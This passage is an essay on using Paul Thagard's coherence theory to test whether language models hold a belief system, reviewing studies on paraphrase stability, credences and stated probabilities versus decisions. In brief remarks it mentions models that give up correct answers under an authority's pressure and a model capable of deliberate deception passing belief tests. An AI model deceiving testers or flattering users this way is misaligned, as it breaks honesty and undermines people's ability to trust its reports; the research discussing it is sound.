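# Thagard's theory of coherence as a test of whether language models have a belief system

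## Thagard's theory of coherence and the question it puts to language models

In the theory of knowledge, coherence is how well a person's beliefs fit together. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its fit with the person's other beliefs, but for a long time they were vague about what fit consists of. Paul Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, defined coherence in a form a computer can work with. In his theory, some beliefs support each other and others conflict, and the most coherent set of beliefs is the one that keeps supporting beliefs together and conflicting beliefs apart as far as possible.

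Thagard developed the theory for people, such as scientists choosing between hypotheses or jurors weighing evidence. It can also help us ask more precisely whether a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has one system of beliefs behind its answers or just produces separate answers. If there is a system, someone who knows a few hundred of a model's answers to a thousand questions can predict many of the rest, and correcting one answer should also correct those that depend on it. Otherwise, someone has to check and correct each answer separately.

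### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) give the exact definition in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, published in *Cognitive Science* in 1998. The definition starts from a finite set E of elements. An element can be almost any mental representation, including a goal or part of an image, but for beliefs the elements are propositions, which one can accept or reject, such as "it rained last night". Two elements that fit together have a positive constraint between them, and two that resist fitting together have a negative constraint. Each constraint has a weight w, a number for its strength.

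Now divide E into a set A of accepted elements and a set R of rejected ones. The division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements on the same side, so that both are accepted or both rejected. It satisfies a negative constraint if it accepts one element and rejects the other. The coherence score W is the summed weight of the constraints that the division satisfies:

W(A, R) = Σ w(i, j) over positive constraints with i and j on the same side + Σ w(i, j) over negative constraints with i and j on opposite sides

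The coherence problem is to find the division with the highest W.

As a small example, someone looks out of the window one morning and has to accept or reject each of five propositions: the street is wet, the parked cars are wet, it rained overnight, a street-cleaning lorry passed overnight, and it did not rain overnight. The weights in this example are invented.

| Pair of elements | Constraint | Reason | Weight |
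|---|---|---|---|
| rain, wet street | positive | rain explains the wet street | 2 |
| rain, wet cars | positive | rain explains the wet cars | 2 |
| lorry, wet street | positive | the lorry explains the wet street, less well | 1 |
| rain, lorry | negative | rival explanations of the wet street | 2 |
| rain, no rain | negative | contradiction | 4 |

Accepting the wet street, the wet cars and the rain, and rejecting the other two elements, satisfies every constraint except the link between the lorry and the street, so W is 10 out of a possible 11. Rejecting only the rain lowers W to 7. No division reaches 11, because the rain and the lorry both cohere with the wet street but not with each other. Thagard and Verbeurgt seek the best available fit and expect some constraints to go unsatisfied.

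A person can check all 32 divisions of five elements by hand, but no computer could check every division of a hundred, so the search has to be approximate. A test of a language model starts with a division instead of searching for one, because the model's answers already sort the propositions into accepted and rejected. The tester then calculates the total weight of the constraints that this division satisfies.

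### Where the constraints come from

For beliefs about matters of fact, Thagard uses explanation to determine which propositions fit together. *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) sets out seven principles from which the constraints follow. This original list, which *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence* (Mills and Gutierrez, 2016) summarises, ends with a principle about the coherence of whole systems and has no principle of competition. Thagard added competition in 1992, and *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) goes through the slightly revised list with examples.

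Thagard's first principle is symmetry. If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for conflict. Coherence therefore differs from entailment, which can hold in only one direction. For example, "Rex is a spaniel" entails "Rex is a dog", but not the other way round.

The principle of explanation creates most of the positive constraints. A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, as the rain does with the wet street. Hypotheses that explain something together also cohere with each other. If a car's battery is flat because the lights stayed on and the night was cold, the lights and the cold cohere with each other as well as with the flat battery. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker each of these links becomes, which builds in a preference for simple theories. Explanation also has to be narrower than logical implication. Otherwise general relativity and today's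 baseball scores would jointly "explain" the motion of the planets, an argument Thagard says scientists would ridicule, and the scores would cohere with the theory.

Analogy adds positive constraints between similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence. If a leaking dishwasher explained last year's puddle on the kitchen floor, that gives some support to the same explanation for this year's puddle.

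Negative constraints come from contradiction and from competition. Thagard counts conflicts of meaning as contradictions, as well as conflicts of form, so "this ball is black all over" contradicts "this ball is white all over" though neither sentence contains a "not". Two hypotheses compete if they explain the same fact, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together. Rain and the lorry compete to explain the wet street. Both could have been there, but once the rain accounts for the water there is less reason to believe in the lorry. Thagard's own example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, where a meteorite and a falling sea level could both have played a part but scientists treat them as rivals. Competition is the most debatable of the principles to use for grading answers. A patient can have two diseases, and a respondent who correctly says so could lose points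 unless the tester sees that the two diagnoses are not rivals.

Data priority concerns single propositions. Thagard gives reports of observation "a degree of acceptability on their own". Someone who sees that the street is wet has a reason to believe it before thinking of any explanation, because we have learned from experience that what we see is usually true. But a report may still be rejected if it fits only with propositions that are themselves unacceptable.

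According to the last principle, acceptability, a proposition is more acceptable the better it coheres with all the others in the system. Even the best available hypothesis is less acceptable if it explains only a few of the relevant facts. For example, an economic theory that explained the stock market crashes of 1929 and 1987 but no other downturn would not be very acceptable, even if nobody had a better explanation of those two.

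### Why observations need priority

Without data priority, the definition has an odd consequence. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) point out in the textbook chapter *Coherence* that W stays the same if the accepted and rejected elements are swapped. In the example, someone could reject the wet street, the wet cars and the rain, accept the lorry and the rainless night, and still score 10. Someone who reversed all their beliefs, and came to think that the Moon is made of cheese and that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands, would be exactly as coherent as before.

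Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem like this, which favours no element over another, a pure coherence problem. A foundational coherence problem requires certain elements to be accepted. A discriminating coherence problem favours certain elements, but they can still be rejected if the others outweigh them. Thagard's theory is discriminating, and Blokpoel and van Rooij formalise it by adding to W a bonus w(d) for each accepted observation d. If the wet street and the wet cars each have a bonus of 3, the sensible division scores 16 while its mirror image stays at 10.

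They also describe how later evidence can undermine an observation. You see the prime minister arrive at parliament by bicycle and conclude that he cycles to work. Then you learn that he lives in another city and notice that a camera crew is waiting every time. It now makes more sense to believe that the ride is for show. In a foundational problem, you cannot reconsider the data in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* classes Thagard's view as a weak foundationalism, meaning that some beliefs have a little support of their own and coherence provides the rest. A model that works only with text has never observed the world directly, and the published theory does not settle which of its propositions should count as observations. A tester might give priority to measurements reported in the text given to the model. If the tester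 gives priority to nothing, the test becomes a pure coherence problem, and a model that is wrong about everything can do as well as one that is right about everything.

### Consistency and probability

In ordinary speech "coherent" often means "free of contradiction", but in Thagard's theory consistency is neither sufficient nor necessary for coherence. "Oslo is in Norway", "seven is a prime number" and "spiders have eight legs" are consistent, but they don't cohere because no constraint links them. The philosopher Laurence BonJour, whose criteria the encyclopedia lists, treats consistency as a minimum requirement. On his account, coherence grows with the number and strength of the inferential connections between beliefs, and shrinks when the beliefs fall into unconnected groups or leave anomalies unexplained.

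Conversely, a division can satisfy every constraint and still contain a contradiction, because Thagard's constraints link only two elements at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three claims about people's heights. The first is that Jane is taller than Martha, the second that Martha is taller than Karen, and the third that Karen is taller than Jane. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit in a note that their account does not handle such cases, although Thagard later reported methods for converting them into pairwise form.

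Probability theorists use "coherence" in yet another sense. For them, degrees of belief are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability, so someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 must give no rain a probability of 0.3. A respondent can obey the axioms perfectly and still have only a collection of separate answers, not a real system of beliefs. In the extreme case, which the axioms permit, the respondent treats every basic fact as independent of every other, so learning one never changes the probability of another.

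Some philosophers use probability to capture mutual support. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides P(A and B) by P(A) × P(B). The result is above 1 if A and B make each other more likely, and exactly 1 if they are independent. Thagard stays with explanation partly for practical reasons. ECHO, his program implementing the seven principles, can be translated into a probabilistic network, but the translation requires many conditional probabilities that nobody can supply.

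### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. "Parameters" is the safer word here because Thagard's theory uses "weights" for something unrelated, the weights on constraints. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the model predicts how a passage continues from its beginning, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Fine-tuning then turns the model into something that answers questions, often by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer.

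A user gives the model a text called the prompt. The model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", the token "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. Software picks a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the computation again. This step of picking a token is called sampling, and it usually involves chance. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, about three runs in ten will produce "no" even though the model hasn't changed, so a single answer is weak evidence about the model.

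Within a conversation, the earlier turns become part of the prompt, so a model can give consistent answers just by rereading what it wrote. Starting a new conversation prevents this because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, the model begins each one in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. Some chatbots store notes from past conversations and add them to the prompt, so a tester has to switch that feature off. This is an advantage over testing people, who remember answering one question while they answer the next.

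Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the prompt, so it can make an answer fit with other things the model has just worked out. A good fit may then come from the reasoning rather than from anything already in the model, so it makes sense to test a model both with and without this reasoning.

Prompting and further training can both change what a model says about the world, but their consequences may differ. A prompt affects only the conversation it appears in, whereas further training changes the model's parameters and therefore every later conversation.

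### Whether the answers express beliefs

None of this establishes that a model believes what it writes. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that a dictionary and tracks in the snow both carry information about the world without believing anything. They argue that a belief is distinctive because truth is its standard of correctness. It is a mistake to believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not, but not to imagine it. A model that has only gone through pre-training has the task of matching its training text. A false picture of the world that helped with that task would meet the standard set for it, so it would not be a belief. They think fine-tuning can change this, because internal states can acquire truth as a standard once training rewards truthful answers. Norms of coherence then apply to those states.

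Herrmann and Levinstein give less weight to the training objective, because a system whose goal is prediction may well track the truth as a means to that goal. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, and humans still ended up tracking the truth about a fair number of things. The two positions are closer than they look. Hofweber and colleagues ask what an internal state is for, while Herrmann and Levinstein ask how the system gets its results, which is easier to study experimentally. In the meantime, "stated belief" is a useful neutral term for a claim a model makes in its answers, whether or not this is belief in the human sense.

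Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of their four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects and use in producing the output. They cite Donald Davidson's argument that isolated "beliefs" which fail to cohere with one another would not be beliefs at all. If Davidson is right, a thousand separate answers from a language model would not count as beliefs, even poorly organized ones.

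### Stability, mutual constraint and revisability

Two papers from 2025 have combined Thagard's theory with language models, but they apply the theory to the material a model processes rather than to the model's own stated beliefs. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) uses a language model to extract the propositions from an argument and draw the constraints between them, and an optimisation program then finds the best division. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) measures how well models draw such networks.

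In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?*, Thagard (2024) tested whether ChatGPT can form and evaluate explanatory hypotheses. In the book manuscript *AI Boom or Doom?*, Thagard (2026) recalls predicting in 2021 that AI would need centuries to close its gaps, and comments, "I have never been so wrong so fast." He also asks whether models like ChatGPT know anything, and notes that their representations and processes differ from those of human minds.

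No published study appears to have taken a language model's answers, linked them by Thagard's constraints, scored how well they fit together, and then changed one belief to see what else changes. Researchers have studied the steps separately, often with no connection to Thagard, and a complete test has to be assembled from their work. It would check whether the model's beliefs are stable, constrain one another, and can be revised.

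Stability means that a model gives the same answer to the same question across different wordings. If it accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should accept "the dog is to the left of the cup". Without stability, there is no definite division between accepted and rejected propositions, and so nothing to score. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use the word differently in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They define the stability of a believed proposition P as the share of other propositions x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold. For example, a model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. Stability in this sense depends on how a belief relates to other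 propositions, so it has more to do with mutual constraint than with wording.

Mutual constraint means that answers to different questions depend on one another. A model that answers in one fresh conversation that it rained should not answer in another that no rain fell. A good fit between answers is not enough to establish mutual constraint, because true propositions fit together anyway. The entries in an error-free almanac fit together very well, but none depends on any other. Mistakes can be more informative. If a model puts a city in the wrong country, we can check whether it also gives that country's currency and official language.

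Revisability means that a change in one belief spreads to the beliefs that depend on it and leaves the rest alone. The almanac lacks this property, because correcting one entry leaves every other entry as it was. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the fit between beliefs at one time from the updating of beliefs over time, and revisability concerns updating. In the wet-street example, suppose the local weather station reports that no rain fell, and this report gets a bonus of 5 as an observation. With bonuses included, the old division still scores 16, but the best division now scores 18. This new division keeps the wet street and the wet cars, gives up the rain, and accepts the lorry, about which the weather station reported nothing. It also leaves the wet cars without an explanation.

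## Asking a model what it believes, in many wordings

To calculate a coherence score, a tester first has to sort propositions into those the model accepts and those it rejects. One question is often enough to find out whether a person accepts a proposition, but a language model's answer can depend on the question's format and exact wording, the rest of the conversation, and chance. The tester therefore has to make several choices before scoring anything.

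### Ways of asking

The simplest format is a yes/no question, such as "Does Lake Baikal hold more water than Lake Superior?" The answer translates directly into acceptance or rejection, but a hesitant yes looks the same as a confident one. Asking for a probability separates the two, but the model may write "90%" and then choose as if the proposition were doubtful. The tester can check this by giving the model a decision that depends on the proposition, such as whether to accept a bet on it, and inferring its degree of belief from the choice.

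Economists like to measure beliefs with bets because people have a reason to take bets seriously. Someone who would rather have a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true presumably finds P more probable. Economists also pay people by scoring rules, formulas designed so that people expect to earn the most by reporting exactly the probability they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that either method works for language models, since a model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. It is probably best to treat a bet offered to a model as another wording of the question, rather than as an incentive to answer honestly.

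Each question should go into a fresh conversation, because models can look more consistent when the questions share one. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, for example, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability in one conversation and for the decision in another.

The tester also has to decide how often to repeat each question. If a model answers yes 70% of the time, the majority of three runs will be no about 22% of the time, and the majority of eleven runs about 8% of the time. Software can remove chance by always picking the most probable token, but then a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one that gives it 0.99. Repeating a question also doesn't correct for a wording that pushes the model towards one answer.

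### Degrees of belief from token probabilities

Repeated runs estimate how likely a model is to answer yes. A tester who can see the token probabilities can calculate this directly, and Hofweber and colleagues build a definition of degree of belief on it, the Minimal Assent Connection. They start from the probability that the next token is "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?" That figure is too low, because a model can also agree by writing "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, which gives as(p), and of all the ways of disagreeing, which gives ds(p). Some probability is left over for replies that avoid the question, for instance by explaining that an AI model cannot discuss such things. They ignore that part and define the degree of belief in p, or credence, as

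cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.60 on ways of agreeing, 0.20 on ways of disagreeing and 0.20 on avoiding the question. Its credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. In practice, comparing just "yes" with "no" may be close enough. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" so they can check separately whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

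The definition doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. A model that tends to say yes could have a credence of 0.7 in both, and Hofweber and colleagues would count that against the model's rationality, not against their definition. But a general tendency to agree raises the measured credence in every proposition, whatever the model has learned about it, so it makes sense for a tester to ask about not-p too before relying much on the number.

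The definition also has practical limits. Companies do not reveal token probabilities for every model. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of "yes" depends on the particular reasoning it happened to write. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their account to "revealed belief", belief as it appears in answers to questions, and accept that the account won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

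With this definition, they can extend to degrees of belief, or credences, their view that norms of coherence bind only models that aim at truth. Pre-training text is full of contradictions, so a model that only imitates it might do well by giving 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial. In a model that aims at truth, this is a fault, by an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between the credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Someone with credences of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p scores 0.45 if p is true and 0.65 if it is false. Someone with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.405 and 0.605, which is more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the axioms of probability, there are others that obey the axioms and are more accurate however the world turns out.

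A chatbot gets both kinds of training, which makes its contradictions hard to interpret. They could be failures of rationality, or the model could be faithfully reproducing contradictory text. To separate the two, Hofweber and some of his colleagues trained a small model from scratch on partly artificial text, controlling how much of it was contradictory. The model's probabilities appeared to track the amount of contradiction. So a low coherence score for an ordinary chatbot may partly measure the incoherence of what people have written.

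### What rewording does to the answers

Researchers tested models with paraphrases before chatbots were common. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that word each fact in several ways. They showed that the pre-trained models of the time often filled in the blank differently when the wording changed.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with open questions, 13 chat models and more careful paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new wordings. The researchers threw out any that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove those that had changed the meaning. Human annotators looked at about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases that both questions asked for exactly the same thing. The models always picked the most probable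 token, so any variation came from the wording.

Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but it changed many individual answers. On short factual questions, GPT-3.5 got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% right when scored by its most common result (right, wrong or not attempted) across wordings. For 22% of the questions, the result in the original wording differed from the most common one, and for 40% the wordings produced at least two different results. Across all the models and subjects, up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results. If even a fifth of a model's answers would change with another reasonable wording, a coherence score calculated from one wording partly reflects the tester's phrasing.

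These figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the figures from Faghih and colleagues may understate how unstable the models they tested were on factual questions, because the grading puts all wrong answers in one category. A model that dates a treaty to 1912 in one wording and to 1915 in another looks stable if both dates are wrong. The score in *RoParQ* (2025) has a similar weakness. It is based on the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of each question, averaged over all the questions. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that average, so halving the average adds one point. A model that gives three different wrong answers to a question has no deviation on it. For a test of belief, it is better to compare the answers with one another than with the answer key. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based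 Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) does this for multiple-choice questions in six wordings each. Only a minority of the models consistently chose the same option in all six, although a model rarely chose more than two different options for the same question.

When a model answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, Faghih and colleagues think it has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) likewise treats such cases as a sign that the model may know the fact even though its answers are unstable. This is plausible for questions like "In which year was the treaty signed?", where a lucky guess is unlikely. It is much less plausible for yes/no questions, because a model that guessed at random on each of five wordings would get at least one right 97% of the time.

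### Where to put the cut-off

Thagard's definition requires each proposition to be either accepted or rejected, and there is no standard way to decide which when a model's answers are mixed. In an invented example, a tester asks a model about Lake Baikal and Lake Superior in five wordings, with ten new conversations for each wording.

| Wording | Answer that counts as acceptance | Runs that accept |
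|---|---|---|
| Does Lake Baikal hold more water than Lake Superior? | yes | 9 of 10 |
| Does Lake Superior hold less water than Lake Baikal? | yes | 8 of 10 |
| Which holds more water, Lake Baikal or Lake Superior? | Baikal | 10 of 10 |
| True or false: Lake Superior holds more water than Lake Baikal. | false | 6 of 10 |
| My teacher says Lake Superior holds more water than Lake Baikal. Is that right? | no | 4 of 10 |

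In 37 of the 50 runs (74%), the model accepts that Baikal holds more water. The verdict depends on the rule and on whether the question about the teacher belongs in the set. That question is about the same fact, but it also tests whether the model will contradict an authority, and some models give up correct answers under such pressure.

| Rule for acceptance | All five wordings | Without the teacher question |
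|---|---|---|
| More than half of all runs | accepted | accepted |
| At least 80% of all runs | undecided | accepted |
| More than half of the runs in every wording | undecided | accepted |
| At least 90% of the runs in every wording | undecided | undecided |

Faghih and colleagues calculate accuracy by similar rules, counting a question as correct if any wording gets the right answer, if the most common answer is right, or only if every wording gets the right answer. The first rule gives a useful upper limit on what a model knows. But it would be a poor test of belief, because a model that answers Baikal in one wording and Superior in another would count as accepting both that Baikal holds more water than Superior and that it doesn't. A majority rule avoids this contradiction but doesn't distinguish a model that barely leans towards an answer from one that is certain of it.

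Stricter rules leave more propositions undecided, and Thagard's division has no place for those. Leaving them out, together with their constraints, can inflate the model's score. In the wet-street example, the best division satisfied 10 out of 11 units of weight, all but the link between the lorry and the street. If the model is undecided about the lorry and the tester drops that proposition, the remaining division satisfies 8 out of 8, a perfect score. A tester should therefore choose the cut-off before calculating any scores, report how many propositions were left undecided, and check whether the result holds with a different cut-off.

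### Stated probabilities and decisions

A cut-off on stated probabilities makes sense only if the numbers reflect something that also guides the model's other behaviour. Yamin and colleagues tested this with four medical diagnosis tasks (structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children) and four models: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They used 200 cases per task and asked about each case five times. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition as present or absent, or declined to decide.

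If the stated probability is the model's real degree of belief, it should contain everything the model has picked up about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses one as ill and the other as healthy. If the patients it diagnoses as ill in such pairs turn out to be ill more often, the diagnosis contains information missing from the stated probability. The probability of an "ill" diagnosis should also never fall as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that, when both conditions hold, nobody can distinguish the model's behaviour from that of a roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. Their proof needs no assumption about how bad the agent thinks a missed diagnosis is.

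All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information condition, though mostly by modest amounts. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The models did better on the condition that decisions should follow the stated probabilities. Nine combinations clearly satisfied it, six were compatible with a weaker version, and only Llama-4 Scout on fever clearly violated it. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both tests would only mean that nobody had refuted the stated belief. A model capable of deliberate deception could also pass them.

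Models whose probabilities matched their decisions did not necessarily have probabilities that were consistent with one another. A model's probability for a disease should equal the weighted average of its probabilities for, say, older and younger patients, but the models typically missed this average by more than a simple statistical predictor did. Consistency about a single proposition is therefore weak evidence of consistency between different ones.

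### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Yamin and colleagues treat the probability a model states as its belief and check whether its decisions fit that probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat every answer, including the stated probability, as an imperfect sign of a degree of belief that nobody observes directly. They ask whether one such number per case is enough to predict the model's next answer.

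They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the proposition is that the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the proposition is that a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the description of a social science experiment, and the proposition is that the average outcome will be higher in condition A than in condition B.

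For each case, nine models responded to 16 prompts. Three ask how likely the proposition is: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 set the same kind of decision at four levels of caution, in three framings. At one of these levels, for example, the model should

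- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%,
- accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not, or
- decide whether to screen when missing an ill patient is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy one.

These amount to the same decision. If the probability of disease is p, the bet earns 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 0.2. The costs balance at the same probability. The other levels correspond to probabilities of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

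Smolin and Wilder write z for the hidden degree of belief in a case, between 0 and 1. The number a model states should scatter around z. For a yes/no decision j, they assume that

logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x / (1 − x) and β_j is positive. A stronger belief can therefore only make yes more likely. The values α_j and β_j belong to the prompt and are the same for every case. Together they determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. With α = 2.8 and β = 2, for instance, this happens when z is about 0.2. These restrictions matter because a hidden number with no restrictions could encode any behaviour at all, and predicting answers from it would show nothing about belief.

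Smolin and Wilder estimated these values from most of the cases, then tested them on cases they had set aside. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then used the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They took pairs of cases in which the model's answers differed and counted how often the predictions put them in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80–95% of pairs correctly and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case made almost no difference.

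For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a framing and a domain that were not used in the estimates. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers for the best models, but considerably less for weak ones. A tester may therefore need only one well-chosen question per proposition for a strong model, but will need many for a weak one.

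The framings also affected weaker models more, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision described in other terms. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make this reasonable. Such differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show in detail, and its decisions came closest to the thresholds in the instructions. Weaker models still answered yes more often when their belief was stronger, so they may have a degree of belief without reliably translating it into the units a question requires.

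This is the best evidence so far that a capable model can have a stable position on a proposition, but in Thagard's terms it concerns only a single element. All 16 answers about a patient concern the same kidney disease, and none shows whether the model's view of the disease fits its view of the patient's blood pressure. In a Werewolf game with two werewolves among eight players, a model that strongly suspects two players should clear the other six, but each case asks about only one player. Every prompt also includes the patient's profile or the game's transcript, so the results show that a model reads the same evidence the same way each time. They don't show that it has a stable belief about a fact it learned in training.

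### Asking about the world or about the model

A tester could ask a model "Is it raining?" or "Do you believe that it is raining?" For people the choice rarely matters, because anyone who sincerely says that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although the two halves could both be true. A chatbot might come close to saying this if it answers a question about the weather and then denies that it has any beliefs.

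In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise the oddity of Moore's sentences. They gave 12 models sentences built from 200 propositions and attributed to a fictional speaker, Robin. They asked whether what Robin says makes sense, using five wordings of the question and averaging the results. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Their answers also depended on whether Robin meant what she said. When she was only reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose on average by 40 percentage points without reasoning and by 53 points with it.

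But the models did not seem to reach these judgments by reasoning about the speaker. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked how likely Robin would be to say the sentence in each. Separately, they asked which situation Robin was probably in, given that she had said it. The two sets of answers should match, but they matched completely in only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. With reasoning switched on, models more often accepted situations in which, according to their other answers, Robin would never say the sentence. Some models mentioned Moore in their written reasoning in nearly nine out of ten cases or more, which suggests that they were applying a rule learned from text.

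Although the experiment concerns Robin's beliefs rather than the models' own, it is a reason to be careful with questions about belief. If a model outputs both "It is raining" and "I believe it is raining", it may have learned only that the two sentences go together. Asking only about the rain avoids this problem.

### Whose belief it is

Even perfectly stable answers leave open what has the belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers separates this from the question of whether models really believe anything. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, and he takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He argues that what has the quasi-beliefs, and what we talk to when we talk to a language model, is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation,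 rather than an abstract model or a piece of hardware.

If Chalmers is right, a tester who asks 500 questions in 500 fresh conversations has questioned 500 short-lived entities with the same parameters. A contradiction between two answers is then a disagreement between two entities, neither of which has contradicted itself. Asking all the questions in one conversation would leave a single respondent, but it could reread its earlier answers and make the later ones fit. For prediction and correction, the parameters matter more than the entity in any one conversation, because every user's conversation shares them. Fresh conversations measure how much agreement the parameters produce without a shared memory.

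Smolin and Wilder roughly estimated how much the individual conversation contributes to a model's answers. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning per case, without asking for a number. They then sampled five stated probabilities from each piece. About half of the variation between answers on the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. This figure leaves out the differences between cases, so it does not mean that half of a model's beliefs are made up on the spot. In a related experiment, answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually not as well as answers from the same piece did. So the parameters and the conversation both contribute, at least in these two models, neither of which is among the strongest.

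Personas also complicate the test. Companies and users can instruct a model to play a character, and a model playing a medieval monk may say that the Sun goes round the Earth. Wilder asks in a blog post whether such a model is a platform that simulates many agents with different beliefs, or one agent that keeps its own beliefs while playing characters. On the first view, the monk's answers and the ordinary assistant's belong in separate divisions with separate scores. On the second, their disagreement might count as incoherence, unless the model is only acting. A tester can at least avoid mixing personas by using the same instructions throughout and treating any other persona as a separate respondent.

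Philosophers also disagree about whether answers are the right evidence of belief. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that belief depends entirely on actual and potential behaviour and on conscious experience, not on how a mind works underneath. Critics worry that standards based on behaviour are too easy to meet. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. That seems right for a single remark, but a behavioural standard is harder to meet when it covers many responses, and ELIZA would do badly on 16 differently framed decisions about a patient's kidneys.

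Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in models from behaviour alone, and would look for an internal representation of truth that the model uses to produce its answers. For example, if a model internally marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, changing that mark should make it give worse advice about going out in the rain. But wording can affect internal measurements too. When they tested probes that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% after they added sentences with "not".

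They also warn against relying on coherence alone, because properties other than truth can produce coherent answers. "Most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to verify", for example, hold for mostly the same ordinary claims. A model that answered every question according to what most people think could be very stable across wordings and fairly coherent. A tester needs some propositions on which common opinion is wrong to distinguish it from a model that answers according to what is true.

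## Drawing the links between beliefs

Once a tester knows which propositions a model accepts and rejects, they need to decide which ones bear on one another. Each link needs a sign, positive or negative, and a weight. A hundred propositions form 4,950 pairs, and most of these are unrelated, like the boiling point of water and the capital of Peru. Researchers who use Thagard's theory have almost always drawn the links by hand, which is too slow for a test with hundreds of answers. A tester can get the links from four other sources.

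| Source of the links | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A database of general knowledge | Anyone can inspect the links | Its rules have exceptions, so correct answers can lose points |
| An inference classifier | It can compare any two sentences | Its mistakes distort the model's score |
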